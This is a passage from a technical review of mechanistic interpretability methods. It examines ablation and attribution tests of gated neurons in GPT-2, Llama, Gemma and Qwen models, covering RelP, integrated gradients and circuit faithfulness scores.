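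Balogh reports that the structure holds for cutoffs from 0.01 to 1.0. This means only that the overlap in the Core stays above 0.45 and that N2123's firing rate varies by at least 11 percentage points across consensus levels. The main reported figures are an overlap of 0.998 and a variation of 94 points, so the results could be much weaker at some cutoffs and still count as robust.

The cutoff of 1.0 is better justified, because it lies in the gap between N2123's two clusters of activations. If the gap is real, N2123 is about as close to a true on/off neuron as we are likely to find in an ungated block. Binarising any other neuron makes sense only if a plot of its signed activations shows a similar gap. Neither paper tests gated neurons. Taking the absolute value of a gated neuron's activation would group the tokens where it adds its down weight with those where it subtracts it. Binarising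 $g$ and recording the sign of $u$ separately avoids this.

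## Testing whether a gate changes the output

Testing whether N2123 and the seven usually-on neurons affect GPT-2's predictions requires an intervention, which means changing an activation while the model runs, letting everything downstream recompute, and comparing the new output with the original. Interventions range from deleting a whole block to altering one of the two signals in a single gated neuron.

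| Intervention | What a change in the output shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a whole block | The block matters at those positions | Which neurons are responsible |
| Remove a group of neurons | The group matters as a set | Whether fewer or different neurons would do the same |
| Remove one neuron | The rest of the model doesn't fully make up for it | Whether its gate or its up reading matters |
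| Force one neuron on | Its activation is enough to cause the change | Whether the model ever uses it that way |
| Change only g, with u fixed | The value of the gate matters | Whether the gate controls other neurons |

### What to put in place of an activation

Every removal replaces an activation with something. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average, and swapped-input ablation uses its value on another input. (The last is also called resampling, or patching if the researcher picks the other input on purpose.)

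Zeroing neurons and replacing their values with those from another input can lead to opposite conclusions about the same neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small gated model, while it answered two-option questions about capital cities. Zeroing them cut the margin between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed the margin by about 1% at most, even when the other question had a different correct letter. The zeroing result alone would normally count as good evidence that the 12 neurons help the model pick the capital.

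This is because their activations hardly vary. The median activation size was 2.53, and the median deviation from a neuron's own average was 0.12. The model depends on a nearly constant output from these neurons, much as it depends on a constant offset in its weights, and there is no sign that they carry information about the particular question. A neuron whose gate never closes would produce the same two results. Swapping is therefore the more relevant test for a gate, because a gate has to change with the input.

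Zeroing a SwiGLU neuron can change the output even when the neuron is inactive. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a model that solves arithmetic puzzles and then marks its solutions as valid or invalid. When a solution is correct, the neurons associated with "invalid" are inactive, but SiLU leaves them slightly negative. The negative sign reverses what they write, so they slightly favour "valid", and zeroing them removes this effect. Mean ablation also has a problem, because it can set a neuron to a value it never takes. If a neuron is at 0 half the time and at 4 the other half, mean ablation sets it to 2, halfway between off and on.

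Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three kinds on one scale. They asked models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the asserted fact. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, then replacing $a$ with any value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}, \qquad m=\frac{a+a'}{2}$$

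A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its partner's value. If the activations are 4 and −4, zeroing the neuron is a dose of 0. If they are 4 and 2, zeroing the 4 is a dose of −3, which goes well past removing the difference and pushes the model towards the wrong verdict. Zeroing a neuron across many prompts therefore applies different doses to different prompts. Replacing the activation with its mean usually puts it near the pair's midpoint $m$, but pairs with similar activations can still get a large dose.

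An ablation test can also go wrong because the code zeroes the wrong values. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) found an existing implementation that was meant to remove single attention heads from GPT-2 but zeroed part of the attention block's output. A matrix has mixed the heads together by that point, so the code removed part of every head's contribution. The same mistake is possible in a feed-forward block, where individual neurons are separate only before the down projection.

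### Removing the whole block

Balogh zeroed the output of layer 11's feed-forward block in GPT-2 Small and grouped the tokens by how many of the seven usually-on neurons were firing. The last column below shows each row's rise in log perplexity, weighted by its number of tokens.

| How many of the seven fire | Perplexity with block | Perplexity without | Increase | Share of the block's total benefit |
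|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 43.3% | 5% |
| 1 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 32.6% | 7% |
| 2 | 12.2 | 16.1 | 31.6% | 7% |
| 3 | 20.3 | 25.7 | 26.7% | 8% |
| 4 | 19.5 | 23.3 | 19.1% | 12% |
| 5 | 39.1 | 46.0 | 17.6% | 20% |
| 6 | 49.3 | 56.5 | 14.7% | 26% |
| 7 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 10.1% | 16% |

The block clearly matters more, per token, where none of the seven fire. Balogh calls this causal validation of the routing, but the experiment removed all 3,072 neurons at once and used N2123 and the seven only to sort the tokens. If one sorted the tokens by part of speech instead and found that the block matters most for articles, that wouldn't show that articles control the routing. A test of routing has to change the supposed router and measure whether the rest of the block then matters more or less.

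Zeroing also removes the part of the output that a linear surrogate could reproduce, so the 43.3% doesn't measure how much the nonlinearity alone contributes on those tokens.

Balogh argues that the block does harm where most of the seven fire. In *Darkness Visible*, the block lowers the correct token's average probability by 0.020 where all seven fire. Yet removing it on such tokens raises perplexity by 10.1%, and about 60% of its total benefit comes from tokens where at least five fire. Both results can hold because perplexity depends on the logarithm of the probability, so very low probabilities raise it sharply. Suppose the block changes the probabilities of two correct tokens from 0.90 and 0.01 to 0.80 and 0.02. Their average falls from 0.455 to 0.41, but perplexity improves from 10.5 to 7.9. The block also moves more correct tokens into first place than out of it (7,674 against 3,530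 where all seven fire). Skipping the block on these tokens, as Balogh suggests, would therefore probably make the model worse by two of the three measures. However, the two papers define firing differently, so they don't cover quite the same tokens.

### Removing groups and single neurons

When Balogh zeroed N2123 alone, perplexity changed by less than 0.1%, however many of the seven were firing. Forcing N2123 on when all seven were firing also had no measurable effect. Balogh compares the neuron to a display that counts votes. The perplexity result fits that comparison and rules out the stronger claim that N2123 triggers the block's computation.

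Balogh then removed the groups of neurons named in the 27-neuron program. The norm column shows each group's share of the output where N2123 is strongly active, and the brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Group zeroed | Neurons | Share of output norm | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core (includes N2123) | 5 | 54% | +0.2% (0.1 to 0.4) |
| Differentiators | 10 | 23% | +1.3% (0.9 to 1.7) |
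| Specialists | 5 | 4% | −0.3% (−0.6 to −0.1) |
| All three | 20 | not given | +2.1% (1.6 to 2.5) |

The Core contributes more than half of the output by norm, but removing it barely changes average perplexity, which is further evidence that the norm is a bad guide to importance. The small average combines a 2.4% increase in perplexity where few of the seven fire with a 0.4% decrease where most do.

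The three separate changes add up to 1.2%, but removing all 20 neurons produces a 2.1% change. Neurons in one block can't influence each other, and no block comes after this one, so the extra change must arise in the final rescaling and the softmax.

Removing the 20 neurons, 0.65% of the block, does about an eighth as much damage as removing the whole block. So they are more important than the average neuron, but any 20 neurons with outputs this large might be too. The experiment lacks a comparison with random groups of 20 neurons that fire about as often and write vectors of about the same length.

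Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, ran a random control on larger groups of neurons, including some in gated models. They selected neurons whose activity tracks how story-like a text is, then zeroed them on 394 texts that people had rated. Zeroing 4,157 such neurons in Llama-3.1-8B (0.9% of the total) raised the loss more on more story-like texts, with a correlation of 0.65. The correlation averaged 0.01 across ten random sets of the same size. They limit their causal claims to the sets, which seems right. Their random sets weren't matched for layer or activity.

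A group of neurons can change a model's answer even if most of its members aren't needed. Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as one where a model has to get from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba". Testing all 4,096 subsets showed that four of the 12 were enough. Across three models, the full group changed the preferred answer on 28 questions, and on 17 of these, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. Because of this redundancy, removing neurons one at a time could make all of them look unimportant.

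### When later layers compensate

A null result would be harder to interpret in any layer before the last, because later blocks read the altered stream and can offset the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that removing one attention layer makes another contribute more, and that late feed-forward blocks push down the model's top prediction. If an ablation weakens that prediction, these blocks may push it down less, which hides part of the ablation's effect.

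The rescaling before the final matrix can have a similar effect. Removing a component often makes the stream vector shorter, so the rescaling enlarges what is left. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this can offset around 30% of an attention head's direct effect, which is the part of its contribution to the token scores that doesn't pass through later blocks.

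The word "compensate" suggests that other components react to the loss, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that they mostly don't. They changed the dose on one or two early neurons and measured how much each later unit $r$ contributed to the correct verdict. For doses between −1 and 1, the contribution was close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit opposes the early neuron's signal in the intact model, and opposes it less as the signal shrinks. The contribution of one such neuron in Gemma-2-9B rose from −2.1 in the intact model to +3.9 as the dose moved further from 1. Someone who only compared the model before and after an ablation would think a backup had switched on.

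Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the responses at three doses and used them to predict the responses at two intermediate doses they had held out. The R² was between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model, which is decent evidence against a sudden switch. The final rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. That is far less than in the work on attention heads, but the comparison is limited because deleting an activation often shortens the stream, while swapping one doesn't necessarily do so. The study covers one task and only units whose weights point towards words about truth or falsity, so the proportion of opposing units may be quite different elsewhere.

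It helps to measure the effect of a suspected early-layer gate on the output twice, once with the outputs of later blocks allowed to change and once with them frozen. If the effect is large only when they are frozen, the later blocks cancel the neuron's effect.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

In 2022, Dai and colleagues reported that some feed-forward neurons in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, store particular facts. They identified these neurons with a gradient-based attribution score. Balogh applied the method to layer 11 of GPT-2 Small and, for each of 20 factual prompts, zeroed the 20 highest-scoring neurons.

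Attempts to remove stored facts raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, although removing a fact should lower it. The probability rose on 17 prompts, barely changed on two and fell by 2.1 points on one. Many of the same neurons also appeared for different prompts, including eight that appeared for at least 16 of the 20, which is odd if each fact has its own neurons. When Balogh copied the activations from a prompt about one country into a prompt about another, none of five capitals transferred.

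These results count against the idea that the selected neurons store these facts. Balogh concludes that they route information instead. A simpler possible explanation is that one of the eight recurring neurons, N2910, is an entropy neuron, so removing it should make the model more confident and raise the probability of a right answer that was already near the top. Checking whether the answer's rank changed, or its lead over the closest alternative, would help distinguish the two explanations.

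It's also strange that neurons with high scores for producing an answer suppress it. The ranking may have ignored the sign of the score, or the gradients may have poorly approximated the effect of removing the neurons.

The wider claims are much weaker. Balogh writes that knowledge arrives through the residual stream from attention, but the stream that enters this block also contains the outputs of eleven earlier feed-forward blocks. We can't determine which of these sources supplied the fact by zeroing neurons in the twelfth. Balogh acknowledges earlier work in which middle-layer blocks promote correct answers, and suggests that the last layer does something different because the prediction is nearly complete by then. That may be true, but if so, the experiment provides very little evidence about methods for editing facts in middle layers.

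Another of Balogh's tests has a similar problem. The summed contributions of the block's unnamed neurons, without the rest of the stream, put the right answer among the top ten tokens for only 18 of 160 prompts. But a block that adds to an existing prediction only needs to raise the right answer relative to its competitors, even if it can't produce that answer on its own. I'd treat the dispute as open for everything except the last block of this 124-million-parameter model.

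### Neurons with demonstrated effects

N2123 may affect the output despite its tiny effect on perplexity. It is an entropy neuron too, and perplexity is a poor measure of what those neurons do because lower confidence helps when the model is wrong and hurts when it is right, so the effects largely cancel in an average. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium and found that entropy, a measure of how spread out the predictions are, fell by over 3% while loss changed by only 0.1%. Measuring entropy or KL divergence would show whether N2123 has a similar effect on confidence.

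In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) fixed neuron 945 in layer 23 of a GPT-2 Medium model at a series of values. As the value rose, the final rescaling shrank the token scores more and entropy went up, while the rank of the correct token stayed about the same. In some cases, though, a higher value lowered entropy. Twenty random neurons from the last two layers had no comparable effect. But the researchers had excluded neurons with unusually long weight vectors from the random set, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the weight vector's direction from that of its length. They also caution that fixing an activation doesn't show how the model normally uses the neuron.

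The best evidence for the mechanism comes from models without the rescaling. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes versions of GPT-2 fine-tuned to work without the normalisation step. Removing entropy neurons from these models had almost no effect on the loss, as expected if the neurons act through that step. Removing them from ordinary fine-tuned models that kept the step had a noticeable effect. Stolfo and colleagues also describe a separate class of neurons that move predictions towards the overall frequency of each token, a sensible fallback when the context gives little information. Blocking the direction that represents frequency reduces these neurons' effect.

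The attention-switching neurons in Gurnee and colleagues' study come closest to gates that control other components. An attention head's weights over earlier positions must add up to 1, and many heads put most of that weight on the first token. The vector a typical head copies from that token is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends there is practically off.

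Gurnee and colleagues used the weights to predict which neurons would make a given attention head attend more to the first token. They took the top-scoring neuron in layer 4 for head 0 of layer 5 and deleted its contribution from that head's input only. The head then attended less to the first token, as the weights predicted, and its output grew. They did not measure the effect on the model's predictions.

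Both kinds of neuron were first identified in ungated models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) used weights to find entropy neurons in three gated models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that these neurons were largely the same before and after post-training. A neuron with the right weights is a good candidate, but its effect on the output still needs to be tested.

Researchers have made stronger interventions on other neurons in gated models. In Ahmad and colleagues' true-or-false task, giving neuron 11065 in layer 18 of Llama-3-8B its value from the opposite statement reduced the combined margin for the correct verdicts from 7.78 to 3.67 (53%). The same swap on one pair of neurons in each of three other models reduced the margin by 54% to 57%. Ahmad and colleagues say that these neurons carry over half of the effect, but a swap reverses a neuron's signal as well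 as removing it. If the response is roughly linear, setting the Llama neuron midway between its two values would reduce the margin by about 26%, which is still a lot for one neuron.

A neuron's effect on one token may not predict its effect on longer text. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) zeroed the down weights of single neurons in Gemma 4 models and measured the probability of the token that would continue a loop. In the E2B model, layers 13 to 15 stood out in these single-token tests, but interventions worked best in layers 10 and 12. In two larger models, the best layer was the same by both measures.

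### Changing the gate and leaving the up reading alone

All of these tests on gated models change the neuron's whole activation, so they don't show whether its gate or its up reading is responsible. *Emotion Across Speech and Faces* (2026) sets the gate's output, $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$, to zero for selected neurons or multiplies it by 1.5, and compares the results with random sets of the same size. This is a reasonable test of the neurons, but it also doesn't isolate their gates, because zeroing $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ makes the activation $\mathrm{SiLU}(g) \cdot u$ zero whatever $u$ is, and multiplying $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ by 1.5 multiplies the activation by 1.5.

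One can isolate the gate by giving it a value from another input while $u$ keeps its own. Write $s$ for $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$. For two inputs, the difference in a neuron's activation splits exactly into two parts:

$$s_1u_1 - s_2u_2 = \bar{s}\,(u_1-u_2) + \bar{u}\,(s_1-s_2)$$

The bars denote averages over the two inputs. Freezing the gate's output at $\bar{s}$ leaves only the first part, and freezing the up reading at $\bar{u}$ leaves only the second. Suppose $g = 2$ and $u = 3$ on one input, and $g = u = 1$ on the other. The activations are then 5.28 and 0.73. The up reading accounts for 2.49 of the 4.55 difference, and the gate accounts for 2.06.

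*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses this design on pairs of true and false sentences in seven gated models. It uses AUC to measure how well one direction in the residual stream separates the true sentences from the false ones. The AUC drops in the three blocks after its peak. Freezing the up readings in those blocks raised the AUC by 0.064 to 0.123, and freezing the gates raised it by 0.008 to 0.113. The up readings had the larger effect in every model except TinyLlama, so the up signal seems to do more to obscure the truth direction in most of these models. However, the sampling error of a single AUC was about 0.022, and some of the gate effects are close to that. The AUC also measures how readable a signal is inside the model, and the model's predictions might not change in the same way.

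The result depends heavily on whether one freezes the gate before or after SiLU. Averaging $g$ before applying SiLU reversed the sign of the result. If $g$ is 4 on one input and −4 on the other, averaging the gate's two outputs gives 1.93, which holds the gate half open, but applying SiLU to the average input gives 0, which shuts it.

*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports a different gate-only intervention on two small trained models. It changes the gate function in every neuron once $g$ exceeds 0.88, and leaves the formula for $u$ alone. The paper gives changes in loss, which correspond to these increases in perplexity:

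| Gate output above g = 0.88 | 9M-parameter model | 30M-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.62 | 3% | 13% |
| Decays smoothly towards zero | 10% | 35% |
| Drops to zero at once | 50% | 161% |

Only 3% of gate readings in the smaller model and 5% in the larger one were above the threshold, but they accounted for about half of the neurons' total squared activation. Trained models depend on large gate values. The mildest change, capping these values, leaves every open gate open but still makes the larger model 13% worse. This suggests that how far a gate opens matters, not just whether it opens. But capping also shrinks the block's overall output, so replacing the large values with their average would be a better test. That would remove the variation while keeping the typical size.

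Models trained from the start with a gate function that closes again at large $g$ did about as well as the SwiGLU models. Their loss was 0.11% lower at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million. So the damage shows what a trained model relies on, which a model trained differently can do without. It is unknown whether this holds for models large enough to be useful.

### A minimum test for a gate

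Calling a unit a gate should require at least the following:

1. Write down a prediction before intervening, from weights or from separate text. It should name the positions, the output that will change and the direction of the change. The attention-switching neuron is a good model here, because its weights predicted which way the head would move.
2. Swap in values from inputs where the gate is in the opposite state, and also from inputs where it is in the same state. Only the first kind of swap should have much effect. Yavuz's 12 neurons would fail this step despite passing a zero-ablation test.
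3. Close the gate where it is normally open, and open it where it is normally closed. The two changes should have opposite effects. Measure entropy and KL divergence as well as perplexity, or a neuron like N2123 may seem inert when it isn't.
4. Repeat everything on random neurons from the same layer with similar firing rates, activation sizes and output lengths, and on the best candidate from the same search in a control network.
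5. For an explicit gate, change $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)$ with $u$ fixed, then do the reverse. If only the change to $u$ matters, the neuron may be important but its gate isn't what matters about it.
6. If the claim is that the unit controls a later one, ablate the target with the gate open and again with it closed.

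## Tracing circuits through gated neurons

Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons. Intervening on each one separately at every position of a ten-token prompt would take about 4.6 million runs of the model, and testing pairs of neurons for connections would take far more. Researchers therefore use attribution, which estimates the effects of all these interventions at once. They keep the neurons with the largest estimated effects, then ablate the rest to check whether the model still behaves the same way. The kept neurons and their connections form a circuit.

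The cheapest estimate uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a neuron's activation changes. Suppose a neuron has activation $v$ on the input of interest and $v'$ on a comparison input. Attribution patching estimates its contribution as

$$(v-v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $m$ is a measure of the output, such as the gap between two tokens' scores. A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every neuron.

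### Where ordinary gradients mislead

A gradient is only reliable for small changes, and opening or closing a gate is a large one. SiLU's slope is zero at its lowest point, near $g=-1.28$, so the gradient there predicts that opening the gate to $g=2$ will change nothing. But with $u=3$, the activation rises from −0.84 to 5.28.

To trace a circuit back through a gated neuron, we have to divide its activation between the gate and up readings. Multiplying each reading by its gradient is the obvious way to do this, but it double counts because the activation is a product. At $g=2$ and $u=3$, this method assigns 5.28 to the up reading, which is the whole activation, and another 6.54 to the gate reading. The total is 11.83, more than twice the activation.

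Normalisation has the opposite problem. Dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length gives a first entry of 0.6. Multiplying each input by its gradient credits 0.384 to the 3 and −0.384 to the 4, so the credits sum to zero instead of 0.6. This happens whenever rescaling the input leaves the output unchanged.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replace the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The score for input $i$ is

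$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

If a gate opens along the path, the average includes the change that a single slope would miss. The scores also add up to exactly $F(x)-F(x')$. This property is usually called completeness, but that word means something else for circuits, so "conservation" is clearer here. For the neuron with $g=2$ and $u=3$, a path from zero gives the gate 2.94 and the up reading 2.34, for a total of 5.28.

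The method takes more compute because it needs a backward pass for each step along the path. It was also designed for a network's inputs, and there are several ways to adapt it to internal neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) mainly tested a ten-step version that moves a neuron's own activation from $v'$ to $v$ while the text stays fixed. They point out that such adaptations don't necessarily keep the original method's properties, including conservation.

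### RelP, step by step

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe a cheaper alternative, relevance patching. Arora and colleagues developed the same method concurrently and applied it to individual neurons. It leaves the model's forward computation alone and changes only how credit flows backwards:

1. Run the model and record its activations.
2. At each normalisation step, treat the divisor as a constant.
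3. In each attention head, treat the weights over earlier positions as constants.
4. Inside $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)=g\,\sigma(g)$, treat $\sigma(g)$ as a constant. At $g=2$, the gate's output becomes $0.88g$.
5. Wherever the gate and up signals multiply, halve the gradient.
6. Multiply each neuron's gradient by $v-v'$, or by $v$ if there is no comparison input.

With the sigmoid frozen, the gate and up readings of the example neuron each receive an attribution of 5.28. Halving gives 2.64 each, so the two sum to the neuron's actual activation of 5.28.

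The factor is exactly one half because doubling the input to a gated neuron with a frozen sigmoid multiplies its activation by four. For any function that scales with the square of its input, multiplying each input by its gradient and summing the products gives twice the output. Without the correction, credit would double each time it passed through a gated block, so a path through ten blocks would get 1,024 times too much credit.

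Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared these estimates with the measured effects of real interventions on 100 pairs of prompts, in which a model had to work out who receives an object. For block outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. GPT-2 has no gated products, so the halving rule didn't contribute to that result. RelP also did better in the gated models they tested, two from the Qwen2 family and Gemma2-2B. But correlation ignores scale, so these comparisons don't show whether the estimated effects are the right size.

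### The equal split is a convention

Several rules conserve the total while dividing it differently. The table applies five rules to the same neuron.

| Rule | Credit to gate | Credit to up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 6.54 | 5.28 | 11.83 |
| Frozen sigmoid, no halving | 5.28 | 5.28 | 10.57 |
| Frozen sigmoid, halving (RelP) | 2.64 | 2.64 | 5.28 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 2.94 | 2.34 | 5.28 |
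| Whole gate output frozen | 0 | 5.28 | 5.28 |

The last three rows all add up correctly, so conservation can't determine which is right. RelP's equal split therefore doesn't show that the two readings mattered equally. RelP would give the same split even if the gate were open on every input and only the up reading ever changed.

The split between $\bar{s}\,(u_1-u_2)$ and $\bar{u}\,(s_1-s_2)$, used earlier to isolate the gate, helps explain the halving rule. This split gives each branch exactly half when both readings are zero on the second input, so the halving rule amounts to comparing every neuron with an imaginary input of that kind. A real comparison input usually gives an unequal split, as in the earlier example with $g=u=1$.

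Halving can also make an estimate worse. If $g$ stays at 2 and $u$ changes from −3 to 3, the activation changes by 10.57. The ordinary gradient predicts this exactly, because the activation is proportional to $u$. RelP predicts 5.28.

Freezing the sigmoid causes a more serious problem for anyone studying gates, because a neuron that matters for keeping a gate closed can look unimportant in the circuit. Suppose an earlier neuron holds a gate shut at $g=-5$ while $u=3$. Removing that neuron lets $g$ rise to 2, and the activation increases by 5.39. RelP predicts an increase of only 0.07, because it keeps $\sigma(g)$ at its closed value of 0.0067.

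RelP also freezes the attention weights and normalisation divisors, so it is poorly suited to finding neurons that act through them. The attention-switching neurons that Gurnee and colleagues studied change where a head attends, but RelP's attribution scores leave out that effect. Entropy neurons such as N2123 work mainly through the final normalisation, whose divisor is frozen.

### Two scores for a circuit

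Attribution only proposes a circuit. Checking it requires ablation in the original model, without any of RelP's approximations. Let $m(M)$ be the average output measure for the intact model, $m(C)$ the measure when only the circuit keeps its activations, $m(M\setminus C)$ the measure when only the circuit is ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ the measure when all candidate units are ablated. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(M\setminus C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

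A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better despite the name. Suppose the correct verb leads the wrong one by 5 points in the intact model and by 1 point with everything ablated. If the lead is 4.6 with only the circuit kept and 1.4 with only the circuit removed, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

Faithfulness and completeness scores are both necessary because neurons can be redundant. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce the right answer, keeping only one group may give perfect faithfulness. But if that group were removed, the other would still produce the answer, so completeness would be poor.

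### Small circuits for choosing a verb

Arora and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four subject–verb agreement tasks. The simplest has inputs such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", not "is". The others put the verb inside a relative clause, after a relative clause, or after a phrase such as "near the cars". For each task, they ranked neurons on 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences, then tested the resulting circuits on 40 held-out pairs by replacing the activations of the excluded neurons with averages.

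Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made from the entries of block outputs. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons, counting the same neuron at two positions as two, was nearly perfectly faithful and complete. That is less than 0.05% of the model's feed-forward neurons. Integrated gradients needed more neurons to do as well, even though it used ten backward passes and RelP used only one.

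Much of the earlier pessimism about neurons seems to come from what researchers counted as a neuron. Previous circuit studies often used entries of the block's output, after the down projection has mixed thousands of activations. In a similar experiment on the small, ungated model Pythia-70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 "neurons" to explain half of the behaviour. They followed an earlier study's method, so they probably counted output entries too. Arora and colleagues attribute the advantage of activations to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately and so favours aligning meaningful signals with individual neurons. Attribution scores for activations also had more extreme values, so a few high-scoring neurons can account for more of the total.

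The 100-fold difference also appeared in Gemma-2-2B, and results in Gemma-2-9B followed the same pattern. Both have GeGLU blocks, so the finding doesn't depend on SiLU. In all three models, the neuron circuits were similar in size to circuits built from learned sparse features, or not much larger. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an informal blog post, reports about 20 hours of experiments on individual neurons in Gemma-2-2B and concludes more cautiously that learned sparse features help, but some causal analysis is possible without them.

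Better attribution may not always require special rules. Arora and colleagues compared methods on a benchmark that builds circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks in Llama 3.1. They scored each method by the distance between faithfulness and 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes, so lower scores are better. RelP and the best method based on ordinary gradients both averaged 0.08 across five tasks, while the best version of integrated gradients averaged 0.10. RelP's advantage therefore seems to depend on the size of the units that make up the circuit. The experiments also tested RelP's rules together, so they don't show how much the halving rule contributes.

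### What the averages leave in place

The figure of 200 neurons depends heavily on the ablation. The averages come from the task's own sentences, so they preserve what those sentences share: all are in English and require a present-tense verb at the same position. A neuron that helps to produce a verb of some kind can therefore be fixed at its average without hurting performance. The 200 neurons are enough to choose between singular and plural, but the model needs many others to narrow the options to those two.

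The circuits also contain only feed-forward neurons, while attention continues to run. In "The secretaries near the cars have", attention has to carry the subject's grammatical number across several words, but the circuit's size does not include that computation.

Arora and colleagues first ranked neurons without comparison sentences, using zero as the baseline, since most real text doesn't come with a matching counterfactual. They then repeated the evaluation with zeros in place of averages. In both cases, activations were still the basis with the smallest circuits, and RelP still outperformed integrated gradients. The ranking of methods is therefore fairly robust, though circuit size can still change with the baseline.

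The narrowness of the tasks is harder to address. The held-out sentences use the same templates as the training sentences, so success on them doesn't show that a circuit works for agreement in ordinary prose. A stricter test would be to find the circuit on one template and evaluate it on another, or on verbs from natural text.

### From Dallas to Austin

The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues used 50 questions like this to trace circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They started from the sum of the five highest token scores and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of it.

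For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. Arora and colleagues selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them by hand into six groups named "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, as expected if the group represents the intermediate step.

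Neuron 8079 in layer 23, part of the "say a capital" group, had a surprisingly large effect through its negative activations. Scaling the neuron by factors from 0 to 2 could change the top answer from the capital to the state in a majority of the 50 questions. The model would then answer, for example, "Texas" instead of "Austin", as if it had stopped after the first step.

The same team later automated the grouping. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, describe each neuron by the input words that contribute to its activation and the output tokens whose scores it changes. An algorithm then groups neurons that are similar in both respects. They chose to have 64 groups for the capitals questions and zeroed each group in turn:

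| Group zeroed | Result for the Dallas question |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" 96.5% |
| Capital city first token | "Texas" 93.4% |
| Dallas Texas | "Austin" 52.7%, "Oklahoma" 22.1% |
| Not southern capitals | "Austin" 98.4% |

The first intervention is good evidence for a separate step that maps a state to its capital. The second suggests that the "Dallas Texas" group helps to identify the state, since "Oklahoma" can begin "Oklahoma City", the capital of a neighbouring state. But "Austin" remained the most likely answer after this ablation, so the group can't be the only source of that information. Zeroing most of the other groups had little effect, either because they aren't needed or because others can replace them.

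Zeroing also can't show whether a group carries information about this particular question, as Yavuz's experiments on questions about capitals demonstrated. Replacing the "Dallas Texas" group's activations with its activations on a question about a city in California would be more informative. If the group identifies the state, the answer should move towards "Sacramento".

### Small circuits are still hard to read

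The 23 selected neurons make a clear diagram, but they are only 9% of the circuit the method found. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

They also excluded 12 neurons by hand because these appeared at many positions in every dataset and were always active. A zero baseline tends to raise the scores of such neurons because it counts their entire activation, even if that activation hardly varies. It is less certain that they can be ignored. Seven of the 12 appear in the results of an experiment where the model had to guess a user's gender. Six of these had lower scores for non-binary users than for the others in at least 95% of comparisons. Their scores therefore vary with the model's guess, although this might only reflect how the total score varies between prompts.

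The number of connections makes a circuit harder to read than the number of neurons does. To find the connections, Arora and colleagues started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and estimated how much each one contributes directly to each later neuron. They needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness on the verb tasks, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

For gated neurons, each of these connections also combines two effects. If a source neuron with activation $a_s$ and down weight $w_s$ feeds a later neuron at the same position, RelP's rules give a direct contribution of

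$$\frac{a_s\,\sigma(g)}{2r}\Big[u\,(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot w_s)+g\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot w_s)\Big]$$

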